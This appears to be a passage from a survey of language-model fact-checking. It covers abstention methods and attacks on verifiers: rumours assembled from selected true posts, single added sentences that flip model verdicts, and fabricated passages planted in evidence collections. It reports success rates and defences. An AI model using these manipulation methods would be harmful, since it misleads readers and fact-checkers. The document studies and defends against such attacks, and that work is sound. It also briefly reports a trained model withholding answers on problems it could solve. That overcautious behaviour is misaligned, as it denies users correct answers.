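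A comparison with the forced answers suggests otherwise. The next table shows what changed when the model was free to withhold an answer. Figures for the medical questions are rounded and given per 1,000 options. The table also compares Yang's system with GPT-5.4 from memory and with plain search.

| System | Withheld | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost | Avoided errors as a share of withheld |
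|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 from memory | 21 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 with trace | 32 | 5 | 27 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 from memory | 3 | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with trace | 36 | 5 | 31 | 14% |
| Yang's system against memory (95 claims) | 6 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Yang's system against plain search (95 claims) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0% |

Under Chow's rule, withholding reduces the total penalty only if the share in the last column is greater than c, the penalty for a missing verdict relative to a wrong one. An editor who sets c at 0.2 would therefore accept both models' withheld answers from memory, but none of the others. The DeepSeek figure from memory is based on only about a dozen options.

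Some of the answers counted as lost when the model had the trace may have been correct readings of it. The scoring used the exam's answer key, but if the trace did not mention an option, "unknown" was the right response to the evidence. This conflict between the answer key and the evidence did not arise when the model answered from memory.

Ranjan and colleagues also use "unknown" as a signal to look something up. GPT-5.5 writes its own reasoning about a question and judges each option against it. For any option it marked "unknown", it consults SNOMED CT, a standard dictionary of clinical terms, and then judges all the options again. Accuracy rose from 92.0% to 96.2%, a net gain of about 168 options. The second round corrected only 64 of the 95 options marked "unknown", so most of the gain came from options the model had already decided.

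One likely reason is that the second prompt tells the model to compare the options and that exactly one is correct. When Ranjan and colleagues repeated the second round without the dictionary on 100 questions, only one answer improved, which suggests that the dictionary mattered too. But the test was small, because few of the 100 questions can have contained an "unknown". A fact-checker also couldn't be given a hint like "exactly one is correct", because claims don't come in sets of four with one true claim in each.

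Simple confidence rules can also lower accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues accept a true-or-false verdict only if at least one passage agrees with it with a stated confidence of 0.6, and accept "supported" only if the judge reports that the evidence covers the whole claim. On AVeriTeC, these and two other rules lowered the accuracy of their single-search system by six points, to 65.0%. Ten judges from eight model families read identical packets, and each had some verdicts replaced by the rules or withheld some itself. As in the Labor Day example, the rules can detect that a reply contradicts itself without showing which part is wrong.

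### Checking the evidence itself

Joren and colleagues asked a model directly whether the evidence was sufficient. *Knowing What's Missing* makes the question more specific. A small Llama model makes five suggestions of what information is missing, and a program picks the one closest in meaning to the others. GPT-4o then looks for that information in the text, and the text counts as sufficient if GPT-4o finds it.

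The repetition is useful because single answers are unstable. Given a sentence saying that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, the model answered once that this showed how much the tour had earned, and once that it did not. The second step also catches cases where the model says a fact is missing but the text contains it, and on some datasets it corrected up to 37% of the errors left by the first step. But it checks only one suggested gap, so if the model names a fact that is in the text and overlooks another that is missing, the procedure wrongly reports that the evidence is complete.

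On questions about BBC articles, this method judged sufficiency correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for a direct question to GPT-4o. On FaithEval, a set of questions whose documents lack the answer, it scored 57.6%, compared with 78.1% for the direct question. It had accepted reasonable inferences that the dataset did not allow. For example, the checker read that private and public operators ran the railways in Victoria, Australia, and inferred that they also owned the lines. After the researchers told it to require explicit statements, its score rose to 90.2%. A checker that always answered "insufficient" would score 100% on this set, so the rise doesn't show how many sufficient texts the stricter rule would reject.

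Another approach is to search for the smallest set of evidence that settles the claim. In *MiniVer-V*, Chen, Kong and Cai (2026) tried this on claims about 195 short videos, 59 of which had insufficient evidence. The evidence was descriptions of video frames, transcripts of speech and web search results. Their program adds one item at a time, starting with the most relevant, and asks Claude Sonnet 4 after each whether the evidence is now sufficient. It stops adding items when the model answers yes with a confidence of at least 0.8, then removes any that prove unnecessary. If ten items aren't enough, it returns "insufficient".

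This used 4.5 items per claim on average instead of 27.7 and did about as well overall as giving Claude everything. Its effect on overcommitment was modest:

| Method | Overcommitted on insufficient cases |
|---|---|
| Model selects its own evidence and answers at once | 56 of 59 (95%) |
| Stepwise search, always followed by a verdict | 47 of 59 (80%) |
| All evidence | 44 of 59 (75%) |
| All evidence, confidence of at least 0.8 | 43 of 59 (73%) |
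| Stepwise search that may end in "insufficient" | 36 of 59 (61%) |

When the search could end in "insufficient", the system caught 11 more of the insufficient cases but also needlessly withheld about 14 more verdicts. About half of those verdicts would have been wrong, so accuracy still rose slightly, from 52.3% to 54.4%.

The remaining 61% is partly a result of the procedure, which stops the first time the model judges the evidence sufficient. Each added item gives the model another chance to make that judgment wrongly, as repeated searches do. The problem is worse with a weaker checker. Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters ended with a single item on 60% of the claims, compared with 17% for Claude, and gained little from the option to withhold. The program also cut every item to its first 150 characters, which may have removed decisive details.

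### Renaming everything in the evidence

Neither of these checks shows whether a model took its answer from the evidence or from memory. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) test this in *Twin Worlds* with a program that replaces each person, place, organisation and date with an invented one of the same type, consistently in both question and evidence. The program makes three such versions, the model answers each, and the program changes any invented names and dates in the answers back to the real ones. If fewer than two of the three answers match the model's original answer, the system withholds the original.

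In one example, the model was asked what position Gareth Bale played in his final season, but the passage it was given said only that he spent much of his career as a winger. The model answered "winger" five times out of five, so a check based on agreement would have accepted the answer. When Bale's name was replaced with "Elian Voss", the model again answered "winger", but with two other names it replied that there was no information. Only one of these three answers matched the original, so the system withheld the answer.

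Nguyen and colleagues collected 200 unanswerable cases in which repeated answers agreed and an automatic rater had judged the evidence sufficient. Their renaming check withheld an answer in 71% of these cases, an agreement check in 9%, and a sufficiency rater in 11%. The comparison favours the renaming check because the researchers chose cases on which the other two methods were likely to fail. Across all FEVER claims in the test, its advantage was small. It raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 62.6% to 65.5%, while another method reached 66.9%.

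Renaming can also remove knowledge that a reader may fairly use. A reader can infer from the train from Paris to Marseille that Ali lives in France, but not once the cities are renamed "Nova" and "Valdecor". A model that reasoned correctly about the original would then fail the test, and the system would withhold a sound answer.

The method should also miss errors that don't depend on memory. Models still treated missing entries in CROWN-QA as disproof, even though its records were already invented. Changing a conference's name would probably leave the mistaken "no" unchanged in all three versions, so the answer would pass the check.

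### Training a model to withhold

Another option is to train the verifier to depend on its evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) first measured how much models relied on their evidence. Over several rounds, they deleted the sentences a model had cited and asked for a new verdict. A verifier that relied on its evidence should soon have changed to "not enough information", but the models often kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence or none.

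The REAL training method shows the model every claim twice, first with the full text and then with the supporting or refuting sentences removed. The correct output is the usual verdict and its evidence in the first case, and "not enough information" in the second. Standard training uses only the first kind of example, so it never penalises a model for giving the same verdict after the evidence is removed. On four datasets, models trained with REAL depended more on the evidence than models with standard training.

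The method works only if the deletion removes all the relevant evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim, but not every sentence that could settle it. If one of the unmarked sentences remains, training penalizes the model for a correct verdict and teaches it to abstain too often. Deng and colleagues reduce this risk by having three other models look for further evidence and deleting whatever at least two of them find.

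Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, can fail in a different way. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on school mathematics. It received one point for a correct answer, nothing for "I don't know", and a penalty for an error. It was right about 70.1% of the time, so with a penalty above 2.34 points (0.701/0.299), answering would score worse on average than saying "I don't know".

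At a quarter of that penalty, the trained model withheld on 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times the penalty, it withheld on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. A penalty of 9.4 points should still have allowed answers with more than about 90% confidence. The model had learned whether answering was better than withholding on average, but not which problems it could solve. TruthRL's three-way reward did produce a mixture of answers and abstentions, so this all-or-nothing behavior is not inevitable, but the size of the penalty needs to be chosen carefully.

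Several methods from 2026 try to make the reward more specific:

- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, sets the reward for refusing at 1 minus the model's estimated chance of answering that particular question correctly. Refusing therefore pays more only when the chance is below 50%. A further penalty applies if the model starts to collapse into one behaviour.
- *Abstain-R1* (2026) gives 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing. For the incomplete Aldmere packet, the model would have to name the 2022 ridership figure to earn the full point.
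- *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a model for ending its reasoning once it has noticed that information is missing. Otherwise, reasoning models may notice the gap and keep trying to solve the problem anyway.

The second method seems the easiest to adapt to fact-checking, because it identifies missing information that a reader or a search program can then look for. It also makes a blanket refusal less rewarding than a justified one. All three methods were developed for answering questions or for other tasks, so their effect on verdicts about claims is still unknown.

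### Guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns almost any confidence score into a guarantee. It needs a set of examples with known answers, as *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains. For a verifier, these could be 99 labeled claims. Each claim's score is 1 minus the probability the verifier gave to the correct label, so a higher score means a larger error. To be right 90% of the time, the method sets its limit at the 90th smallest score.

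If the limit is 0.70, the method keeps every label for a new claim that has a probability of at least 0.30. If the verifier gives 0.50 to "refuted", 0.35 to "not enough evidence" and 0.15 to "supported", the method keeps the first two, so the system withholds a directional verdict. If only "refuted" remains, the system can return it. Over many claims, the kept labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the verifier was.

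This guarantee requires the new claims to resemble the old ones, as if all had been drawn from the same source in random order. A newsroom that uses last year's claims to set its limit loses the guarantee when a new subject dominates the news. The 90% is also an average, as *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) notes of the standard method. Claims with conflicting evidence are rare enough in AVeriTeC that a verifier could get every one of them wrong and still meet the 90% guarantee.

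The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among the verdicts a reader sees. Suppose a method guarantees that the labels it keeps will include the correct one for 90% of claims, and it checks 1,000 claims. For 600, it keeps several labels, always including the correct one, and withholds a verdict. For the other 400, it keeps one label and publishes it as the verdict, and 100 of these are wrong. The method kept the correct label for 900 of the 1,000 claims, which meets the guarantee, but a quarter of the published verdicts are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* therefore aims to control the selective error, which is the error rate among the answers given.

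Any such method must give up a minimum number of answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) cites a result by Kotte for a system with an error rate of μ and a target of α. The system must withhold at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of its answers. This is what would be left out by a perfect method that withheld only errors. With an error rate of 30% and a target of 10%, the minimum is 0.20/0.90, or about 22%. The verifier with twenty claims in the earlier table had the same error rate and had to withhold half its verdicts to reach 10%, because its confidence did not separate right from wrong well enough.

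The guarantee also depends on the labels used to set the limit. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* makes this point about programs that translate questions into database queries, whose reported risk depends on how researchers decide which queries are correct. In fact-checking, the problem is most serious when evidence conflicts. Xu's two reviewers disagreed about which conflicts should stand, so the same system could meet a 10% limit under one reviewer's labels and exceed it under the other's.

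## Steering a verdict with true but selected evidence

An interested party can sometimes select or add true evidence to obtain a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" that the full record would not justify. For example, a manufacturer can publish only the trials that went well, and a campaigner can repost only the accurate reports that fit a rumour. A verifier that checks the passages one at a time will miss this because none of them is false.

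Sometimes the selected passages support the claim, and only the omitted evidence counts against it. A verifier that reads those passages perfectly will still answer "supported". In other cases the passages only suggest the claim, so a verifier that kept strictly to its evidence would withhold a verdict. Being willing to withhold a verdict therefore protects against the second problem, but it protects against the first only if the verifier also considers who selected the passages and what they were selected from.

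### What three favourable studies are worth

Suppose the claim is that a treatment works, and a reader initially thinks it equally likely to be true or false. Each study has a 0.75 probability of a favourable result if the treatment works and 0.25 if it doesn't, so a favourable result is three times as likely if the claim is true. Three favourable studies, taken at face value, multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the probability that the claim is true to 27/28, or about 96%.

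Now suppose the manufacturer picked the three from ten studies, and would have shown three favourable ones whenever there were at least three. The reader has then learned only that at least three of the ten were favourable. This is almost certain if the treatment works, but it also has a 47% chance if it doesn't. The odds that the treatment works are therefore about 2.1 to 1, a probability of 68%. With twenty studies to choose from, a useless treatment would produce at least three favourable results 91% of the time, and the probability that the treatment works falls to 52%.

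| Studies the three came from | Chance of at least three favourable if the treatment works | The same if it doesn't | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 2% | 96% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 47% | 68% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 91% | 52% |

Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.8, the verifier should answer "supported" in the first two rows and withhold a verdict in the last two. But the packet is the same in all four rows, so the verifier can't determine which row applies by reading it more closely. A confidence score that is well calibrated on packets of unselected evidence doesn't help either, because it will be about 96% in every row.

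### What silence tells a sceptical reader

In 1981 the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each published an analysis of what are now called disclosure games, in which one side can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose everyone knows that a company has ten studies and can show as many as it likes. A company with ten favourable studies will show all ten, because showing fewer would make it look like a company with a worse record. A company with nine then has the best record among those that cannot show ten, so it shows all nine for the same reason. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, down to the company with none.

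A sceptical reader can therefore count every hidden study as unfavourable. If the company shows three studies out of ten, the reader infers that the other seven went badly. The odds are then 27 to 2,187, or 1 to 81, and the probability that the treatment works is about 1%. The 68% in the table is higher because in that case the company showed only three favourable studies even when it had more, perhaps for lack of room in the packet. Selecting evidence doesn't help a sender who could have shown more if the reader reasons this way.

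The argument fails if the reader doesn't know how much evidence the sender has. Suppose the reader thinks the company is equally likely to have had three studies or ten, and that it shows three favourable ones whenever it can. Seeing three favourable studies then gives the company's claim a probability of 74%. A company hiding seven unfavourable results benefits because the reader can't tell it from one that had only three studies.

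It also fails if there are innocent reasons for leaving evidence out. A pipeline that passes at most eight passages to its judge omits nearly everything, so one more omission is weak evidence of anybody's motives. The reader also has to know that an interested party selected the evidence. Passages from a web search look like a sample of what exists, even if a company's press office wrote most of the pages that rank highly. Language models are probably not sceptical enough by default, given how often the models in CROWN-QA treated a digest of highlights as a complete index.

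### Rumours built from true posts

The experiments on language models mostly concern hints. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models would accept a rumour after reading only true posts about the event. The same group at the University of Liverpool published a follow-up, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, November 2026). The follow-up adds several tests, but both papers report the same acceptance rates for the same 14 models, so they amount to one main experiment.

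The researchers used Twitter posts about six news events, including the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the siege of a café in Sydney. They had 4,950 posts labelled as true or as ordinary reporting to use as source material, and 1,090 rumours labelled false or unverified. For each rumour, GPT-4.1 mini selected true material, turned it into a series of short posts, and revised them until they seemed to favour the rumour. It was not allowed to present the rumour as fact, and it checked the posts against the originals. The researchers call this Generative Montage, after the film technique in which viewers connect separate shots for themselves.

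The model under test first summarised the posts without being told which rumour they were meant to suggest. It was then asked whether the posts supported the rumour. The eight proprietary models accepted an average of 74.4% of the rumours, and the six open models 70.3%. (The January paper gives 70.6% for the open models, but its per-model figures average 70.3%.) Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the fewest, at 42.4%, and Claude 3 Haiku the most, at 91.5%. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier.

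One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. The posts placed him at the scene near the beginning and later reported his death, but none gave the order of the deaths. The model inferred that he died first and accepted the rumour.

In a control experiment with 158 of the rumours, three small open models accepted between 6% and 20% of them when they answered from general knowledge without any posts, and between 57% and 89% when they had the prepared posts. The models therefore did not accept the rumours simply because they remembered them.

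Selection alone does not explain the effect. For the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full procedure had an acceptance rate of 77.0%, compared with 26.8% for a version that did everything with a single prompt. Both could use the same true material, so much of the difference must come from how the posts were written and arranged. The posts were also rewritten versions of real ones, and during construction only the model that wrote them checked whether they were true.

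In a few of the published examples, the posts come close to stating the rumour. For the rumour that the gunman in the 2014 Ottawa shooting was a convert to Islam, the draft behind the posts says that reports mentioned a conversion. A model that answers "true" there has not gone beyond the evidence. Such cases may be uncommon, since a later check found a post that would establish the rumour in only 6.3% of 158 feeds, but GPT-4.1 mini did that check too.

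Hu and colleagues also showed six open models each post separately, found the one that most raised belief in the rumour, and removed it from the full set. This reversed a "true" verdict in 15.5% of 223 feeds, compared with 4.8% when they removed another post at random. Putting the influential post among ordinary reports had no consistent effect. But those reports were paired with 251 different claims, and the influential posts came from feeds about only 37 rumours, so most of the posts can't have been written for the claim being checked. The result therefore does not show whether ordinary reporting dilutes a selected post.

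However, a strong reaction to one post is not a sign of manipulation, because good evidence can also move a model a long way. In invented worlds where a program could check which claims followed from the evidence, models accepted 96% to 100% of the claims that did. Their reactions to individual posts varied at least as much as in misleading accounts. A monitor that tracks only the model's reactions therefore cannot distinguish good evidence from a suggestive hint.

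### One added sentence

In the rumour experiments, the attacker controlled everything the model read. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the attacker could only add one sentence to the original evidence, and that sentence was supposed to follow from it. Such a sentence contains no new information, so by Bayes' rule it should not change the odds.

The sentence can cast doubt on whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. In one example, a program copies log entries into a web page without making them safe, so anyone who can write to the log can insert code into the page. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly called the program vulnerable, with a confidence of 0.93. When told, also correctly, that the program never writes past the end of a certain block of memory, the model changed its verdict to "safe" with a confidence of 0.98, even though that is a different kind of safety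 and has no bearing on the flaw.

The study tested 18 models on 1,000 medical research questions, each with the abstract of a relevant paper, and 1,000 pieces of program code, half of which were vulnerable. Luna wrote the added sentences. Each model's result included only the cases it had answered correctly before the attack. On average, the attack reversed 54.9% of the correct answers from proprietary models and 80.0% of those from open models.

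For those averages, the attacker tried up to ten sentences on each case, one at a time, and succeeded if any of them changed the answer. The first sentence alone changed the answer much less often.

| | Proprietary, medical | Open, medical | Proprietary, code | Open, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence only | 18.6% | 25.8% | 24.1% | 60.4% |
| Best of ten | 57.8% | 66.8% | 51.9% | 93.1% |

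An attacker who cannot test sentences on the target gets an intermediate result. When Luna had to choose one sentence without seeing any response to it, the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra, the most accurate model on the medical questions, was 26.8%, compared with 47.6% for the best of ten.

The code results for open models are hard to interpret. These models were right on only 54.4% of the code on average, where guessing would get 50%. A model that guessed at random each time would almost certainly change its answer at least once in ten repeats, even without an attack. The open models were not guessing at random, and some nearly always gave the same verdict on the original code, but a "correct" answer from a model with so little skill is easy to overturn. The 80.0% average depends heavily on these cases.

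A controlled comparison gives a better idea of how much the sentence's content matters. It used Luna as both attacker and target, with 100 cases of each kind and three attempts per case.

| What the added sentence did | Medical answers changed | Code verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified the main inference | 55% | 37% |
| Qualified an inference on a side issue | 27% | 21% |
| Restated a fact neutrally | 11% | 28% |

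On the medical questions, a sentence aimed at the main inference changed five times as many answers as a neutral restatement. On code, the rates were 37% and 28% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.136), so adding any note may account for much of the effect.

Even the medical result needs some care. The added sentence was numbered like the rest of the abstract, and nothing showed that an outsider had written it. A reader would naturally take it for the researchers' own warning about their study and might reasonably become less sure of the conclusion. The experiment did not test how often people do the same. In a separate call, Luna also judged whether the successful sentences were true to their source, and it rejected 11.9% of the medical ones and 4.2% of those about code.

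Checking the input for suspicious sentences did not work well either. Luna identified the added sentence in fewer than 10% of the successful attacks, but flagged something in about a quarter of the untouched medical abstracts. A confidence threshold would have caught few of the errors on code, because Luna's stated confidence was at least 0.8 in 91% of the verdicts the attack reversed.

### Could the models have withheld a verdict?

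In the main rumour experiment, the models could answer only "true" or "false". For most feeds the correct answer was "not enough evidence", which the models could not give. A successful attack therefore made the model answer "true", the equivalent of "supported", and a model could resist only by answering "false", even though the posts seldom showed that the rumour was false. The acceptance rates measure how often models choose "true" when they must pick one of the two answers. They may be much higher than the rate at which the same models would go beyond the evidence if they could also answer "not enough evidence".

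The code task also allowed just two verdicts, so each reversal went to the opposite side. The medical questions allowed "yes", "no" and "maybe", and any change from the correct answer counted as a success. Hu and colleagues do not report how many answers moved to "maybe". A true remark about a study's limitations could easily move an answer there, so that a verdict is needlessly withheld. This would help someone block a verdict but not obtain one.

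The November rumour paper comes closest to testing a third option. Hu and colleagues gave four open models the prepared posts for 158 rumours and 80 true claims. They then repeated the test, this time also allowing the answer "uncertain" and adding a monitoring program. When the program found that the posts promoted a claim without establishing it, the models were warned of this and advised to answer "uncertain" rather than "true". An answer counted as accurate if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. Accuracy rose by 11 to 29 points, and by 6 to 14 points in a version with invented names and newly written posts.

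The warning and the extra option were introduced together, so it is unclear whether the extra option caused the gain. The gain is also less impressive than it looks, because two thirds of the claims were rumours and a program that never accepted a claim would have scored 66%. With both changes, the four models scored between 68% and 77% on the version with invented names, and lower on the version with real ones.

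None of these experiments tests a model on the same selected evidence with and without the option to withhold a verdict, while keeping everything else the same. The existing posts would make this test simple to run, as long as the results listed "true", "false" and "uncertain" separately for rumours and true claims. An extra label greatly reduced one-sided verdicts in Xu's experiments, but the packet there contained evidence on both sides. Selected evidence may give a model no reason to use the extra label, so the improvement could be much smaller.

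### Requiring the evidence to establish the claim

The monitoring program in the November paper uses GPT-4.1 mini to decide whether each post alone, if accurate, would make the claim true. A post quoting the official notice of an airport's closure meets this standard, but repeated posts about delayed flights and stranded passengers only suggest that the airport has closed.

Only 10 of the 158 rumours and 31 of the 80 true claims (38.8%) had a post that met this standard. A verifier that answered "supported" only in these cases would give 41 verdicts, an answer rate of 17%, and 10 of them would endorse a rumour. It would withhold a verdict on 49 true claims. That number would probably be somewhat lower in practice, because the posts for the true claims came from the same procedure as those for the rumours, which was designed to suggest a claim without stating it. News reports about a real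 closure would usually mention the notice.

Part of the problem comes from looking at posts one at a time. If one annual report gives the Aldmere tram's ridership for 2022 and another gives it for 2023, a checker needs both to establish that ridership rose. Hu and colleagues make the same point about a plane's rapid descent, which can be inferred only by comparing altitude readings. They suggest checking each step of such an inference, but have not tested this. A checker that is allowed to combine passages can also combine them wrongly, which is how the models came to accept the rumours.

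The standard does not help when the selected evidence explicitly supports the claim. The three published trials that the manufacturer chose to show each report a benefit, so each supports the claim directly. The standard would also have to change to guard against a single added sentence, because that sentence does follow from the source. Hu and colleagues propose a separate check on whether the complete evidence justifies changing the verdict. In the web page example, the checker would have to recognize that a remark about memory does not address the original flaw. They have not tested this check either.

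### Tracing who supplied the evidence

Another defence relies on who wrote a passage and ignores how convincing it is. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, studied models that return only a probability, an option or a score, such as TypeSafe's Jev. They wrote comments that argued about the facts on record without adding any. In one case, two outside comments presented a sarcastic review's phrase "best enjoyed by frat boys" as praise, and Jev's rating moved from negative to neutral. Comments like these changed 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions and between 47% and 67% of those made by five other models.

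Wang and colleagues' defence, the Provenance Gate, runs the decision again without any text from unauthorised sources. If the two decisions differ, the system keeps the one it reached without that text. Rewording the unauthorised text can't defeat the gate, because the final decision doesn't depend on it. The gate stopped every attack they replayed, used at most one extra model call per decision, and still accepted new facts from authorised sources.

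Ignoring the comments loses no information in this case because they contain no facts. Wang and colleagues refer to the theory of cheap talk, which covers messages that are free to send and impossible to verify. If the sender's interests differ enough from the reader's, a rational reader ignores the messages. A reader can verify selected studies, however, and they still carry some information. Three favourable studies out of ten raise the probability from 50% to 68%, and a gate that discarded them would leave it at 50%. A fact-checker that reads the open web gets nearly all its evidence from outsiders, so removing outside text would leave it with almost none.

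A less strict version keeps the passages but records the source of each, so that several passages from one party count as one selection. This requires knowing who supplied them. In the rumour experiments, the posts appeared under several made-up account names and looked like independent reports.

The same applies to agreement between models. Hu and colleagues had five copies of a model read the same posts and vote, and the majority accepted 60% to 75% of the rumours, depending on the model family. A judge that saw the posts and all five reports accepted 58% to 70%. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, three models discussed cases that included the added sentence. The discussion turned 55 of 232 correct team verdicts into wrong ones and corrected only 11 of 232 wrong ones. The sentence had already misled one of the three models in each of these cases, so the rates don't apply to ordinary cases.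 All three models had read the same evidence, and the discussion gave them no new information for correcting a mistake.

### Looking for the rest of the record

A verifier can counter selection most directly by looking for what the sender left out. Suppose the verifier knows that the manufacturer chose its three favourable studies from ten, and the verifier's own search finds one of the other seven at random. If that study is favourable, the probability that the treatment works rises from 68% to 93%. If it is unfavourable, the probability falls to 45%. A single unselected study can therefore move the probability well above or well below a threshold of 80%.

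Finding one study against a claim means little if the verifier kept searching until it found one. Even a treatment that works has a 94% chance of at least one unfavourable result in ten studies. A verifier that treated any such result as a conflict would withhold a verdict on nearly every true claim of this kind. It would also be selecting its evidence, but against the claim. To avoid this, it can search with neutral wording and count the results on each side, or fix the number of results in advance.

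Knowing how many studies exist helps as much as finding more of them. Clinical trial registers list trials before they have results, so a reader can see that a company has published three of its ten trials. A verifier could put that count in the packet, like the note "8 of 312 entries" on a shortened register. Most subjects have no such register, so the verifier has to guess how much evidence exists.

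The search also takes extra model calls, and it can return irrelevant or unreliable pages that look like counter-evidence, such as the page that contradicted the BBC about Paul Pogba. An opponent of the claim may have planted some of these pages. In the rumour experiments, the models could read only what the attacker had prepared, so the results don't show how many rumours a search would have stopped.

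## Planting evidence to force a verdict or to block one

Someone willing to invent evidence is not limited to what the true record contains. They can publish a false document where a verifier's search is likely to find it, either to obtain a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" or to prevent a correct one. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) mentions precedents on Wikipedia, where editors removed political scandals and one edit changed the description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

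### Claims with little genuine evidence

Claims are easiest to attack when the verifier would otherwise have withheld a verdict. The incomplete Aldmere packet gives the tram's ridership for 2023 but not for 2022. A planted page could supply an invented, lower figure for 2022, and nothing else in the packet would contradict it. A careful verifier would then answer "supported", which would be a correct reading of the packet. If the search had also found the operator's annual report with both figures, the verifier would have had to weigh the planted page against it.

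Under Bayes' rule, the effect of planted passages depends on how much genuine evidence there is. Suppose each passage triples the odds in favour of its side, and the verifier gives a verdict only when one side reaches a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the odds start even and there is no genuine evidence, two planted passages supporting the claim raise its odds to 9 to 1, enough for "supported". If four genuine passages count against the claim, its odds are 1 to 81 before the attack and 1 to 9 after it, so the verdict is still "refuted".

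Early experiments fit this account. Abdelnabi and Fritz attacked verifiers built for FEVER and found that generated supporting evidence could change both "not enough info" and "refuted" verdicts to "supported", sometimes even with the genuine evidence still in place. Planting evidence hardly worked on claims that the genuine evidence supported. Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, added fabricated articles to the evidence collections of several verifiers. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that claims labelled "not enough info" were especially vulnerable in these experiments, although fabricated text made up a similar share of the evidence for refuted claims.

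Those verifiers were far smaller than current language models, but the weakness has persisted. In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked fact-checkers built on large language models. They sorted FEVER claims by the model's answer from memory, its answer with retrieved evidence, and the correct label.

| Before the attack | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Memory, evidence and correct label all agreed on a true-or-false verdict | 52% |
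| Memory and evidence disagreed | 75% |
| All three were "not enough information" | 98% |

The verifier had correctly withheld a verdict on every claim in the last row, but this did not protect it from planted evidence. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, found a similar pattern in software-security agents. The agents rejected false claims about well-documented flaws but accepted false claims in all seven recent cases where they had nothing to check the claims against.

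### Overturning a verdict that the evidence supports

In the main experiments by Wu and colleagues, the fact-checkers had genuine evidence and had already reached a true-or-false verdict. The attacker could add one to five short passages per claim to the evidence collection, but had no access to the language model or the search program. The passages had to be readable and could not contain hidden instructions. Wu and colleagues tested 11 models on general, scientific, climate and health claims, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the verdict from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse.

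The average success rate was 86%, but this seems to describe the case most favourable to the attacker, in which five passages are planted and the verifier reads only five. The search found nearly all the planted passages, so the verifier read almost nothing else. When the verifier read ten passages, half of them genuine, the success rate was 80% for open models, 67% for reasoning models and 65% for commercial ones. The next table shows averages over the four sets of claims for three of the models, each reading ten passages.

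| Model | One planted passage | Five planted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 68% |
| o1-mini | 48% | 63% |

The first column is perhaps more worrying, because a single passage reversed the verdict in roughly 40 to 50% of cases. However, not all of the other nine passages supported the correct verdict, because a search returns ten passages even when fewer are relevant, and many claims in these datasets have only one or two passages that settle them.

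Wu and colleagues also attacked agents that searched repeatedly and rephrased their own queries, but the extra searching did not help the agents. As the number of planted passages grew, the attack's success rate rose from 37–65% to 88–94%. The researchers attribute this to the agents' tendency to settle on a confident answer when evidence conflicts, instead of withholding one.

*FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested two more elaborate fact-checkers, DEFAME and InFact, which break a claim into smaller questions and search for evidence on each. InFact had won the 2024 AVeriTeC competition. The attacker could not see inside the systems but could submit a claim, read the verdict and explanation, and then add fabricated items to the evidence collection for that claim, which held 823 genuine items on average. The tests used only AVeriTeC claims that the system had correctly judged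 supported or refuted. The paper reports how many verdicts flipped between supported and refuted, and how many became wrong in any way. The difference between the two figures is the share that changed to a withheld verdict.

| System | Planted items per claim | Verdict flipped | Changed to a withheld verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | about 8 | 42% | 13% |
| DEFAME | about 66 | 64% | 11% |
| InFact | about 8 | 46% | 19% |
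| InFact | about 66 | 60% | 17% |
| Single search on the whole claim | about 8 | 43% | 25% |
| Single search on the whole claim | about 66 | 66% | 20% |

Breaking up the claim gave hardly any protection against this attack. It had given some against an earlier one, which flipped 57% of verdicts in the single-search system but only 42% in DEFAME at the higher number of items. Some verdicts might have changed without an attack, because the models' answers varied from run to run and the test included only claims they had got right the first time.

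Part of the attack's strength came from the explanations that the systems give their users. When the attacker chose which parts of a claim to target without using the explanation, the flip rate for DEFAME at the lower number of items fell from 42% to 35%. Hiding explanations and evidence as a defence would leave readers without what they need to check a verdict. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 reduced the flip rate more, to about 25%. All these models are now old, and newer ones may resist the attack better.

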